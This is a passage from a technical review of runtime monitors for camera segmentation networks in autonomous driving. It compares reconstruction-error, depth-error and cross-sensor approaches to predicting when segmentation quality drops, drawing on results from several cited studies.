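### When unfamiliar images reconstruct well

Every unfamiliar collection in these experiments had a lower PSNR than the training images. The main objection to using reconstruction as a monitor is that the PSNR of unfamiliar images can be just as high.

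Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained each autoencoder on images of one handwritten digit and tested it on the others. An autoencoder trained on zeros, with a bottleneck of 16 numbers, reconstructed some other digits better than at least 48% of the test zeros, so any threshold that caught those digits would also have rejected those zeros. The results depended heavily on the training digit. With the bottleneck size that worked best for reconstruction error, the AUROC was 0.999 when the training digit was one and 0.778 when it was eight.

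Their explanation was the weakness that Bouman and Heskes later proved for linear autoencoders, which can reproduce some images far from all the training data. They therefore added a second measure, the distance between the image's code *z* (the numbers in the bottleneck) and the average code μ of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in standard deviations and allows for correlations, which the covariance matrix Σ describes:

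$$D_M = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

In the earlier two-pixel example, an autoencoder trained on (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8) reconstructs (50, 50) perfectly. But the code for (50, 50) lies about 18 standard deviations from the average training code, so its distance shows that it is unusual. Combining reconstruction error with this distance improved the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, but for fives the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802.

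Distance in the code does not detect every unfamiliar image. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on zeros and ones and found a mixture of both digits whose code lay between the two groups. Its reconstruction error was 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed training image. The code of an image midway between two groups may lie close to the overall average, in which case a Mahalanobis distance of this kind would rate the image as very familiar.

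For driving, the objection is more worrying when it concerns images that are simply easy. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) studied models that estimate how probable an image is. They trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. New photographs of animals and vehicles needed 3.46 bits per colour value and house numbers only 2.39. Fewer bits mean a more probable image, so the model rated the unfamiliar collection as more probable. Three different types of model behaved this way, and averaging five copies of one of them made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate animals and vehicles as more probable.

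The house numbers had about the same average colour as the training images but varied less. A model of a single pixel shows why this matters. If the model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average log-probability of data with mean 0 and variance *v* is a constant minus *v*/2. The subtracted term is 0.5 for training data with a variance of 1 but only 0.125 for data with a variance of 0.25, so the less varied data appear more probable. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that moving pixel values towards mid-grey made images more probable, and that images of one uniform colour were the most probable they tested. Fog similarly moves the pixel values in a street image towards grey.

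Like probability, PSNR can rise on degraded images. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained several autoencoders on clean images and tested them on degraded ones. One was a variational autoencoder, whose training also pushes its codes towards a simple distribution. It averaged 27.59 dB on clean images but 37.01 dB on the most heavily blurred ones, so the typical error fell from about 11 grey levels to 4. Its AUROC for detecting blur was 0.133, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A plain autoencoder reproduced both clean and blurred images almost perfectly, at 63.04 dB and 62.72 dB. Its AUROC was 0.568 for blur and 0.440 for rain.

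Löhdefink and colleagues' autoencoder reaches a PSNR of 28 dB on the Cityscapes validation images, which is closer to the fidelity of the variational autoencoder. A dirty or badly focused lens might well raise the autoencoder's PSNR while making pedestrians harder to detect.

### Why the order can reverse

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, worked out when unfamiliar images will have the lower error. They studied diffusion models, which learn to recover images from noisy versions. For an ideal model of this kind, they proved that the difference in average squared error between unfamiliar and familiar images has two parts:

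$$E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{home}} = (D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{home}}) + M, \qquad M \ge 0$$

$D_{\text{new}}$ is the error that would remain even with a model made for the unfamiliar images, and $D_{\text{home}}$ is the same for the familiar ones. *M* is the error added by using the wrong model. Suppose $D_{\text{home}}$ is 10, $D_{\text{new}}$ is 4 and *M* is 3. The unfamiliar images then have a total error of 7, compared with 10 for the familiar ones, so they appear more familiar.

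Löhdefink and colleagues trained one autoencoder on Cityscapes and another on Berkeley DeepDrive, so we can do a rough version of this calculation from their tables. The Cityscapes autoencoder's PSNR fell from 28.24 dB on Cityscapes validation images to 21.26 dB on those from Berkeley DeepDrive, a drop of 6.98 dB. The autoencoder trained on Berkeley DeepDrive reached only 25.37 dB on the Berkeley DeepDrive validation images. About 2.9 dB of the drop therefore reflects how hard those images are to reconstruct (or how varied they are), and the other 4.1 dB comes from training on a different dataset.

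In the other direction, the autoencoder trained on Berkeley DeepDrive scored 25.13 dB on Cityscapes, 3.1 dB below the one trained on Cityscapes (28.24 dB). This penalty is not much smaller than before. But Cityscapes images are 2.9 dB easier to reconstruct, so the PSNR fell by only 0.24 dB from its level on Berkeley DeepDrive, and the DM is low despite a substantial mismatch.

The same arithmetic applies to segmentation. Using the network trained on the other collection lowered mIoU by 22.3 points on the American images and 22.8 on the German ones. The overall losses were much further apart, at 40.0 and 5.1 points, because Cityscapes is also easier to segment, by 17.7 points. DM followed the accuracy in both directions largely because the images that were easy to reconstruct were also easy to segment, which may not be true in fog or blur.

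### Replies to the objection

One reply is to treat an unusually good score as suspicious too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, observed that the most probable single image need not resemble anything the model would produce. If an image consists of 3,072 independent, normally distributed values, uniform grey at the mean is the most probable image. But random samples lie about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations away from it, and practically never near it. Their test flags a batch of *M* images if

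$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right| > \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average of −log *p* over the training images. To set ε, they drew many batches of *M* validation images, computed the left-hand side for each, and took a high percentile of the results. This makes the threshold depend on the size of the batch, which twice the validation DM does not.

DM is two-sided in the same way, because the earth mover's distance treats shifts in either direction equally. The blurred images that raised the variational autoencoder's PSNR by 9.42 dB would have a DM of at least 9.42 dB, whereas an alarm triggered only by low PSNR would class them as exceptionally familiar. The absolute difference in mean PSNR would work just as well here. Neither measure helps when the new images are easier to reconstruct and this cancels out the drop in PSNR from mismatch, as nearly happened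 with the Berkeley DeepDrive autoencoder on Cityscapes. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that their test's success could vary drastically between types of model, even on the same two collections.

Another approach is to correct for how easy each image is. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) adjusted the probability score using an estimate of the image's complexity, and found that this performed comparably to existing detectors or better. Comparing several autoencoders has a similar effect, because an easy image is easy for all of them and only the differences between their errors matter. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker, 2025) trained a small autoencoder and a segmentation network for each domain.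 It processed each image with the segmentation network for the domain whose autoencoder had the lowest error, much as Pomerleau had chosen between steering networks.

This worked perfectly for telling Cityscapes from ACDC, a collection of fog, rain, snow and night images. On simulated images in five conditions (day, night, rain, fog and overcast), it chose correctly 77% of the time. Some wrong choices did no harm, and in a few domains the method's choices gave better segmentation than the network trained for that domain. The perfect result on Cityscapes and ACDC may be partly due to differences in how the two collections were recorded, as well as differences in weather. The method always selects one of the networks, so by itself it would not reveal a domain that suits none of them.

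It at least requires little computation. Each of these autoencoders has 35,000 parameters, while the last downsampling layer of Löhdefink and colleagues' encoder alone has about 4.1 million. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* lists computationally demanding generative models among the drawbacks of earlier monitors, and it includes DM in that group.

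Other researchers changed the training so that unfamiliar images reconstruct badly. Ordinary training lowers the error on familiar images but does not constrain it on others. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) turns the error *E(x)* into a probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. Probabilities must add up to one, so the error cannot be low everywhere, and training has to raise it on images unlike the training data.

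Yamaç and colleagues used a more direct method, which they call push and pull. They corrupt a clean training image *s* to get $\tilde{s}$, and the autoencoder turns this into a reconstruction $\hat{s}$. The loss pulls the reconstruction towards the clean image and pushes it away from the corrupted one:

$$L = d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\bigl(0,\ \alpha\,d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\bigr)$$

Here *d* is a distance between images and α sets the strength of the push. An autoencoder that copied the corrupted image would score badly on both terms. Combining this training with ordinary reconstruction of clean images raised the plain autoencoder's AUROC from 0.568 to 0.889 for blur and from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain. Applying the method again to the codes raised these figures to 0.903 and 0.958. The rain result is more impressive because the training included artificial blur but no rain. The method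 still depends on choosing corruptions that cover the relevant ways images can change, and its guarantee applies only near the sampled corruptions.

Some proposed fixes keep the reconstruction error but add other evidence. Javid and colleagues slightly perturb the noisy input and measure how much the diffusion model's internal features change. Combining this sensitivity with the reconstruction error raised the average AUROC on 12 pairs of image datasets by about six percentage points over the strongest earlier methods. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares batches using values from throughout the model. It criticises many earlier corrections for reducing a model's response to one or a few numbers, and DM likewise relies on a single number per image.

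*Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) compares the segmentation network's output for the original image with its output for the autoencoder's reconstruction. This makes the comparison more relevant to driving. Blurring an unusual housefront would matter little if it was still recognisable as a building, while losing a pedestrian would matter a great deal.

A score that separates domains perfectly may still not predict segmentation accuracy. Sämann and Gross's averaged scores separated the domains perfectly, but among images from outside the source domain, the mIoU tended to fall as the PSNR rose.

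## Using errors in estimated depth to predict segmentation quality

DM works on batches of images, and at best it ranks domains by how much accuracy a network has lost. In *Online Performance Prediction of Perception DNNs by Multi-Task Learning With Depth Estimation*, Klingner and Fingscheidt (2021), from the same Braunschweig group, estimated the mIoU itself for each image. Their network estimates distances as well as classes. A car with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, can check those distances while it drives. If they are badly wrong, the segmentation is probably poor too. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Klingner, Bär and colleagues, 2021) made the mIoU estimates more accurate.

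### How a network learns depth from video

A depth network takes one camera image and estimates a distance for every pixel. The distances don't need to be labelled, because ordinary video contains enough information to test the estimates. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) describes a 2017 design by Zhou and colleagues that trains the depth network together with a pose network, which estimates how the camera moved between two neighbouring frames. A program can use the distances and the movement to calculate where each pixel of the current frame should appear in the neighbouring one, then redraw the current frame using the neighbour's colours. If both estimates are right, the redrawn frame closely matches the real one.

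For a pixel *p* with estimated depth *D(p)*, the matching position in the neighbouring frame is

$$p' \sim K\,T\,D(p)\,K^{-1}p$$

From right to left, $K^{-1}$ turns the pixel into a viewing direction, and *D(p)* places a point at the estimated depth in that direction. *T* converts the point to the coordinate frame of the camera's other position, and *K*, which holds the focal length and image centre, turns it back into a pixel.

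Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and a signpost stands 20 m ahead and 3 m to the right. It appears 700 × 3/20 = 105 pixels right of centre. After the car moves 1 m forward, the post is 19 m ahead and appears at 110.5 pixels. If the network had estimated the post's depth as 10 m, it would sample the post's colour at 116.7 pixels instead.

Training reduces the difference between the real frame $x_t$ and the redrawn one $x_{t'\to t}$, which is called the photometric loss. Klingner and colleagues used

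$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{t'}\left[\frac{0.85}{2}\bigl(1-\text{SSIM}_i(x_t,x_{t'\to t})\bigr)+\frac{0.15}{3}\lVert x_{t,i}-x_{t'\to t,i}\rVert_1\right]$$

where *N* is the number of pixels. SSIM (structural similarity) compares small patches of three by three pixels, and the other term is the average difference over the three colour channels. The minimum is over the previous and next frames, because a parked car may hide a piece of kerb in one but not the other. A small extra term encourages smooth depth except where the colour changes sharply.

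The loss assumes a static scene because the formula moves every point by the camera's motion alone. A car ahead moving at the same speed as the camera stays in the same place in the image, as a very distant object would, so training pushes its estimated distance towards infinity. Klingner and colleagues reduced this problem by masking out pixels that do not appear to move.

The loss also relies on constant brightness. *Bootstrapped Self-Supervised Training with Monocular Video for Semantic Segmentation and Depth Estimation* (2021) describes this as the assumption that two pixels showing the same point should have the same intensity. Reflections on a wet road violate this assumption because they shift as the camera moves. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018) therefore lists matte surfaces among the usual assumptions.

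Video from one camera also leaves the overall scale unknown, because doubling every distance and the camera's movement would produce the same redrawn frame. Klingner and colleagues therefore compared the depth estimates with measured distances on validation images and applied the median correction to the test images.

In principle, a car could monitor the photometric loss instead of using LiDAR. But on a featureless surface the loss can be low even when the estimated depth is wrong, because any depth gives a good match, and fog makes more of the image featureless.

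### From depth error to a predicted mIoU

Klingner and Fingscheidt's network has one encoder, which turns the image into internal features, and two decoders, which turn those features into classes and depths. While the car drives, the monitor computes the share of pixels with roughly the right depth:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}\left[\max\left(\frac{d_i}{\bar d_i},\frac{\bar d_i}{d_i}\right)<1.25\right]$$

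Here *L* is the set of pixels with a LiDAR measurement, $d_i$ is the estimated distance and $\bar d_i$ the measured one. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For an object 20 m away, any estimate between 16 and 25 m counts as right. A second-order polynomial then converts the depth accuracy into a predicted mIoU:

$$\widehat{\text{mIoU}} = \theta_0+\theta_1\,\text{ACC}+\theta_2\,\text{ACC}^2$$

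Fitting the three θ values requires images with both segmentation and depth labels. It also requires images on which the network does badly, so the researchers disturbed the images with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) and two adversarial attacks, FGSM and PGD, which calculate small pixel changes that mislead the network. They applied each at 12 strengths, from a quarter of a grey level to 32 levels out of 255.

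In the follow-up experiments, the researchers trained segmentation on the labelled Cityscapes training images and depth estimation on 28,937 images from KITTI video. They fitted the regression on 50 other KITTI images and tested it on 150 more. For both sets, they used the depth labels supplied with the images in place of a live LiDAR scan.

Klingner and colleagues also report the original design's results on the same test images. The correlation between depth accuracy and mIoU was 0.77. The predicted mIoU was off by 6.01 percentage points on average, with a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 7.70 points. For a straight-line fit with correlation ρ, the RMSE is √(1 − ρ²) times the RMSE from always guessing the average mIoU. Always guessing the average would therefore have given an RMSE of about 12 points, which the monitor reduced by a little over a third.

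The depth method did much worse on Cityscapes. *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder* (Bär, Klingner and colleagues, 2022) lists a correlation of 0.58 and an average error of 12.19 points. It credits these figures to the follow-up paper, but the follow-up tested only KITTI, so the labels for the two papers are probably swapped. The root mean squared error was 15.71, and by the same rough calculation a constant guess would have an error of about 19.

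### Training order, shared layers and averaging

The follow-up changed the order of training, the number of layers the two tasks share, and the number of images used for each estimate. The table gives results on the 150 KITTI images. The mIoU is for undisturbed images, and the correlation and average error also include disturbed ones.

| Design | mIoU | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
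| Separate segmentation and depth networks | 34.97% | 0.67 | 7.55 points |
| Depth decoder added to a finished segmentation network | 34.97% | 0.86 | 4.45 points |
| Both tasks trained together | 37.51% | 0.77 | 6.01 points |
| Segmentation, then depth decoder, then both together | 39.43% | 0.84 | 5.33 points |
| The same order, with four decoder layers also shared | 33.94% | 0.88 | 4.07 points |

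The top three designs come from the original paper, and the other two are new. Klingner and colleagues preferred training segmentation first, then the depth decoder, then both together. This gave better segmentation and a smaller prediction error than joint training alone. Sharing four decoder layers improved the predictions further but lowered mIoU by 5.5 points, a poor trade-off in a car, where the segmentation matters more than the estimate of its quality.

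Averaging predicted and actual mIoU over several images helped more. The average error fell from 5.33 points to 3.88 with three images and 3.02 with 11. If the errors were independent from image to image, averaging over 101 images would cut the error to about a tenth, or 0.5 points. The error instead levelled off at 2.68, which means much of it must be common to many images, and averaging cannot remove that part.

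Klingner and colleagues averaged over images drawn at random from the test set instead of frames from labelled video, which is scarce. They then used simulated video to estimate how far apart frames must be to differ as much as random images do. The gap was 100 to 200 frames on two lively routes, but on three others, with a monotonous highway or a barely moving car, frames never became that different. If images are taken 100 frames apart at ten frames a second, the 11-image estimate arrives 50 seconds late, after a car at 50 km/h has travelled about 700 metres. They suggest using this estimate for slow changes such as nightfall and the single-image estimate for fast ones.

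### Why depth and segmentation fail together

Both tasks depend on the same pixels, so noise that blurs the edge of a car makes the car harder to classify and locate, but the table suggests that shared features matter more. The top two designs have the same segmentation accuracy and differ in whether the depth decoder uses the segmentation network's encoder. Sharing the encoder cut the average error from 7.55 to 4.45 points. If a disturbance corrupts the shared features, both outputs suffer, which need not happen when the networks are separate, as they are in DM. The attacks may exaggerate the benefit, though, because an attack on a shared encoder can disrupt both tasks at once, whereas real weather isn't designed to disrupt a network.

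On undisturbed images, depth accuracy and mIoU were not highly correlated. Klingner and colleagues conclude that the method relies on the two tasks degrading together under disturbance. The method therefore reveals little about which ordinary street scenes are hard to segment. The tests also covered only noise and attacks, and the regression had already been fitted on all four kinds. The experiments didn't test whether the method could detect night, snow or a new country.

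Fog could make depth accuracy a misleading predictor of segmentation quality by interfering with the LiDAR. Droplets scatter laser light, so distant objects may return no measurement, and the score excludes pixels without one. Suppose that in clear air the estimated depth is right for 850 of 1,000 measured pixels, an accuracy of 0.85. In fog, the 400 most distant pixels return nothing, and 570 of the remaining 600 are right. The accuracy rises to 0.95, which raises the predicted mIoU even though fog obscures the camera's view. Droplets could also produce false echoes close to the car, which would make good depth estimates appear wrong.

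*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that redundant sensors may not be enough when the same conditions degrade several of them. It also describes calibration faults, in which every sensor seems to work but their relative positions are wrong. A LiDAR knocked out of position would lower the measured depth accuracy and trigger a warning about a segmentation network that was working normally.

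Depth error can also fail to reveal poor segmentation of unfamiliar objects. A kangaroo on the road is a solid object on a flat surface, so a depth network may well place it within 25% of its true distance, even if the segmentation network has no class for it. The segmentation network can even miss a familiar pedestrian with little effect on the depth score, because depth accuracy weights all pixels equally, while mIoU weights all classes equally. Conversely, a mirrored shopfront can ruin the depth estimate but still be easy to recognise as a building.

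### What the method costs

The monitor needs LiDAR whenever it operates, video for training, and labelled images with measured depth for the regression. The best segmentation also required training segmentation and depth estimation together, which is awkward for a manufacturer that has already approved a segmentation network. Adding a depth decoder to a finished network avoids this problem and gave good predictions.

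Ideally, the video comes from the place where the car will drive. When Bär and colleagues tested the depth method on KITTI, it reached a correlation of 0.77 using KITTI video but only 0.54 using Cityscapes video, even though both versions used KITTI labels for the regression. A monitor for unfamiliar places is less useful if it needs recordings from them first, though unlabelled video is cheap to collect. Bär and colleagues later replaced depth with image reconstruction, which needs neither video nor LiDAR.

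Depth estimation has become common since 2021. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes large general-purpose depth models as widely useful in robotics, and camera-based depth as a cheaper alternative to LiDAR in driving. A car that uses camera-based depth instead of LiDAR has nothing to check its depth estimates against. A large ready-made depth model would also share no encoder with the segmentation network, and it might still estimate distances accurately in conditions where the segmentation fails.

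### Agreement between sensors and between frames

A more direct approach runs a second perception model on LiDAR data and checks whether it disagrees with the camera model. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports such a system on a test vehicle. The camera model classified a poster as a truck, while the LiDAR model found only sparse points and no vehicle. The monitor flagged the mismatch, and the system saved the scene for retraining. This example shows how the check works but doesn't measure how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

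In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence on how much such a check could catch. They ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on nuScenes, a collection of short city drives, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. An object counted as found only if a predicted box overlapped the true one enough when viewed from above, so a badly placed box counted as a miss.

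| Distance | Neither found it | LiDAR only | Camera only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 5.2% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 70.9% |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.9% | 7.7% | 30.2% |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 19.1% |
| All | 31.2% | 22.4% | 8.6% | 37.8% |

Disagreement cannot reveal an object that both detectors miss. The camera detector missed 53.6% of objects, and the LiDAR detector found 42% of those. It found 72% of the camera's misses within 10 m, but only 24% beyond 50 m. The two detectors also tend to miss the same objects. The LiDAR detector missed 39.8% of objects, so if the misses were independent, both would miss about 21% (53.6% × 39.8%). Both actually missed 31.2%, and the rate was higher than independence predicts in every distance band. Small, distant or partly hidden objects are hard for both sensors to detect. For example, both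 detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few laser returns.

Cao and colleagues used disagreement to map how reliable each sensor tends to be at a given distance, direction and density of laser returns, rather than to raise an alarm. They supplied the map to four detectors that combine camera and LiDAR. This raised mean average precision, the standard detection score, by up to 1.3 points.

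Successive frames can reveal errors without a second sensor. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trained a monitor on the internal activity of a LiDAR detector over several frames. The monitor had to recognise frames in which the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car, which made up about 15% of the test frames. It needs labelled examples of the detector's mistakes, unlike a simple test of whether consecutive outputs agree.

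Using four frames, which span 1.5 seconds, instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded and so also contain some objects it detects with high confidence. To catch 95% of the bad frames, the four-frame monitor also had to flag 76% of the good ones, giving about 870 correct warnings and 3,900 false alarms on the 6,019 test frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a lightweight supporting signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

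## Reconstructing the image from the segmentation network's own features

The monitor that Bär and colleagues published in 2022 needs only the camera image. They added a second decoder to a trained segmentation network, which reconstructs the image from the network's internal features. If the reconstruction is poor, the monitor predicts a low mIoU.

DM also relies on reconstruction, but its autoencoder is a separate network, so its output doesn't show what information the segmentation network has kept or lost. If glare makes the segmentation encoder produce the same features for a pedestrian as for the wall behind, a separate autoencoder may still reconstruct both correctly. A decoder that uses the segmentation network's features can't, because those features no longer distinguish the pedestrian from the wall.

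A drawback of using the segmentation network's features is that training for segmentation encourages the network to discard details that don't affect the class, such as the colour of a car. Part of the reconstruction error therefore comes from missing information that the network never needed.

### Training and calibration

Bär and colleagues trained SwiftNet, a light segmentation network with 11.8 million parameters, on the Cityscapes training images. They then froze it and trained only the new decoder, on the same images, to minimise the mean squared pixel error. Freezing the network guarantees that its segmentation stays the same. In preliminary experiments, training segmentation and reconstruction together made the segmentation worse, whereas joint training with depth estimation had improved it.

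While the car drives, the monitor computes the PSNR of each reconstruction and converts it into a predicted mIoU with a second-order polynomial, as the depth method does for depth accuracy. Fitting the polynomial, called calibration, again requires labelled images. Bär and colleagues calibrated on 59 Cityscapes images from Lindau and tested on 441 from Frankfurt and Münster. For KITTI, they used 50 images for calibration and 150 for testing. They disturbed every image with the same kinds of noise and attack as in the depth experiments, each at 12 strengths, which gave 49 versions of each set, including the originals.

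Bär and colleagues define the strength ε as the root mean square change in a colour value. For Gaussian noise, this is the standard deviation. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some values to 0 or 255, which moves each by about half the full range. Changing about 6% of the values is therefore enough to reach the greatest strength, 32 grey levels. FGSM moves every value by exactly ε, in whichever direction makes the segmentation worse. PGD takes 40 smaller steps, which together may change a value by at most ε.

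### Reconstruction compared with depth

The table sets the results beside those of the depth method. Both errors are in percentage points of mIoU.

| Test images | Monitor | Calibrated on | Correlation | Average error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Reconstruction | Cityscapes | 0.90 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| Cityscapes | Depth, using Cityscapes video | Cityscapes | 0.58 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
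| KITTI | Reconstruction | Cityscapes | 0.73 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| KITTI | Reconstruction | KITTI | 0.73 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| KITTI | Depth, using Cityscapes video | KITTI | 0.54 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| KITTI | Depth, using KITTI video | KITTI | 0.77 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| KITTI | Depth decoder on a finished network, using KITTI video | KITTI | 0.86 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

Reconstruction did better than depth on Cityscapes, although the depth experiment used a slightly different set of test images. On KITTI, depth did better when its network was trained on KITTI video. The reconstruction decoder was trained only on Cityscapes, and the average errors were almost equal when the depth network was trained only on Cityscapes video.

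In that last comparison, reconstruction has a higher correlation but not a lower error, partly because the two methods monitored different segmentation networks and SwiftNet's accuracy seems to have varied more. By the same rough calculation as for depth, always guessing the average mIoU would have given an RMSE of about 15 points for SwiftNet and 12 for the other network. Compared with these guesses, reconstruction cut the RMSE by about a third, depth with Cityscapes video by about a sixth, and the best depth design by half.

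Recalibrating on 50 labelled KITTI images reduced the reconstruction method's average error from 11.6 to 8.0 points. The correlation stayed at 0.73 because it is measured between mIoU and PSNR, before the polynomial is applied. A car entering a new country would have no labelled images from there, so the 11.6-point error better indicates how the monitor would perform.

### Why the correlation mostly reflects noise

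PSNR was of little use on undisturbed images. Its correlation with mIoU was −0.01 on the Lindau images and −0.42 on the KITTI calibration images, where better-reconstructed images tended to have worse segmentation. The correlation was also low among images disturbed at the same strength. Bär and colleagues concluded that the overall correlation is high only because stronger disturbances lower both PSNR and mIoU.

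This can happen with just two images. Without noise, they might have PSNRs of 30 and 31 dB and mIoUs of 60% and 50%. With heavy noise, the PSNRs might fall to 18 and 19 dB and the mIoUs to 15% and 5%. At either noise level, the image with the higher PSNR has the lower mIoU, so the correlation is −1, but over all four cases it is 0.95. In the real experiment, the undisturbed images were one version out of 49, so they could have little effect on the overall correlation.

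PSNR is bound to fall when noise is added, because it compares the reconstruction with the noisy image. Suppose the decoder copies the scene as well as before but reproduces none of the noise. The squared errors then add up, so the typical error in grey levels is

$$e = \sqrt{e_0^2 + \varepsilon^2}$$

where $e_0$ is the error without noise. In Lindau $e_0$ was about 8 grey levels, a PSNR of 29.9 dB. Noise of strength 16 would reduce this to 23.0 dB and noise of strength 32 to 17.8 dB, even if the segmentation were completely unaffected. The real decoder may reproduce some of the noise, but the calculation fits another of the researchers' findings. PSNR depended almost entirely on the strength of the disturbance, while mIoU also depended heavily on its type. A simple estimate of image noise might have predicted mIoU about as well, and Bär and colleagues did not compare their monitor with one.

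*Dem2TA* (2026), a paper on turning raw sensor data into colour images, explains why pixel error and task error can differ. Pixel error measures how large a change is, whereas the effect on a perception network also depends on where the change occurs and in which direction. For a small change δ, the network's loss *J* changes by approximately

$$J(x+\delta) - J(x) \approx \nabla J \cdot \delta$$

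where the gradient ∇*J* lists how fast the loss rises with each colour value. Take an image with two values and a gradient of (3, −1). Changing the values by (2, −2) raises the loss by 8, and changing them by (−2, 2) lowers it by 8, though both changes have the same size and so the same PSNR. FGSM always chooses the harmful direction, while random noise usually comes somewhere in between.

*A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics* (2025) found a similarly weak relationship without using this decoder. Common scores that judge an image without comparing it to an original only weakly predicted how well networks performed. Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis suggests why good reconstruction need not go with good perception. With *K* features, reconstruction and a labelled task have the same best solution only if the *K* main patterns of similarity among the training images match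 those among their labels. Two street scenes can look alike because both are full of grey buildings, even if only one contains pedestrians.

### Skip connections

An encoder shrinks the image in stages, and its deepest features describe large regions at low resolution. Skip connections (also called lateral connections) carry features from earlier, more detailed stages directly to the decoder. They help a segmentation decoder place edges precisely, and a reconstruction decoder can use them to copy fine texture.

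Bär and colleagues trained the decoder with and without these connections. The table shows the correlation between PSNR and mIoU on the calibration images.

| Images | Skip connections | Undisturbed | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper | FGSM | PGD | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindau | No | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Lindau | Yes | −0.01 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
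| KITTI | No | −0.29 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| KITTI | Yes | −0.42 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Bär and colleagues also built a decoder that mirrors the encoder. Skip connections raised its PSNR in Lindau from 21.5 to 31.8 dB, reducing the typical error from about 21 grey levels to 7. The connections probably raise the correlation under noise because they make the score more sensitive to noise. If neither version reproduced any noise, noise of strength 8 would lower the PSNR by only 0.6 dB without the connections but by 4.0 dB with them.

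On undisturbed images, the skip connections also let the decoder bypass the deepest features, where the network has largely separated the classes. The remaining error then probably depends more on fine texture, such as foliage, than on recognition failures. But the evidence that skip connections remove a useful correlation is thin. With 59 images, a correlation must exceed about 0.26 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the 0.19 measured without them may be due to chance, although the −0.42 on 50 KITTI images is unlikely to be.

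Designers who want to detect unfamiliar images may therefore prefer to leave out the skip connections. *Revisiting Medical Image Retrieval via Knowledge Consolidation* (2025) describes removing them to force a decoder to work only from the features it receives. Bär and colleagues kept them because they wanted the highest overall correlation. The size of the decoder mattered much less than the connections did. Mirrored decoders of three depths had correlations of 0.81 or 0.82 without skip connections, and when the connections were included, a decoder with 0.95 million parameters did as well as one with 11.2 million.

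### A real change of city

Bär and colleagues argue that the missing correlation on undisturbed images does not matter in practice. A high PSNR goes with a high mIoU on average, so a car could ignore the predicted mIoU above some PSNR threshold and treat the segmentation as reliable. Their figures for undisturbed images allow a test of this argument, because Lindau, Frankfurt and Münster are different cities in the same collection.

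| Undisturbed images | PSNR | Average mIoU per image |
|---|---|---|
| Lindau | 29.9 dB | 49.4% |
| Frankfurt and Münster | 29.4 dB | 61.4% |
| KITTI, test images | 20.6 dB | 34.2% |

Lindau's mIoU is 12 points lower than that of the other two cities, although its PSNR is 0.5 dB higher. A car going from Lindau to either city would need no alarm, because its segmentation would improve. But a car going from Frankfurt to Lindau would lose 12 points, and a PSNR threshold low enough to accept the average Frankfurt image would also accept the average Lindau image. With only 59 images from Lindau, a few hard scenes could account for part of the gap.

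The same gap helps explain how a correlation of 0.90 can accompany an average error of 10 points, since a constant offset like this one does not affect correlation. A polynomial calibrated on Lindau would predict an mIoU of roughly 49% at this PSNR, but undisturbed images from the other cities average 61%.

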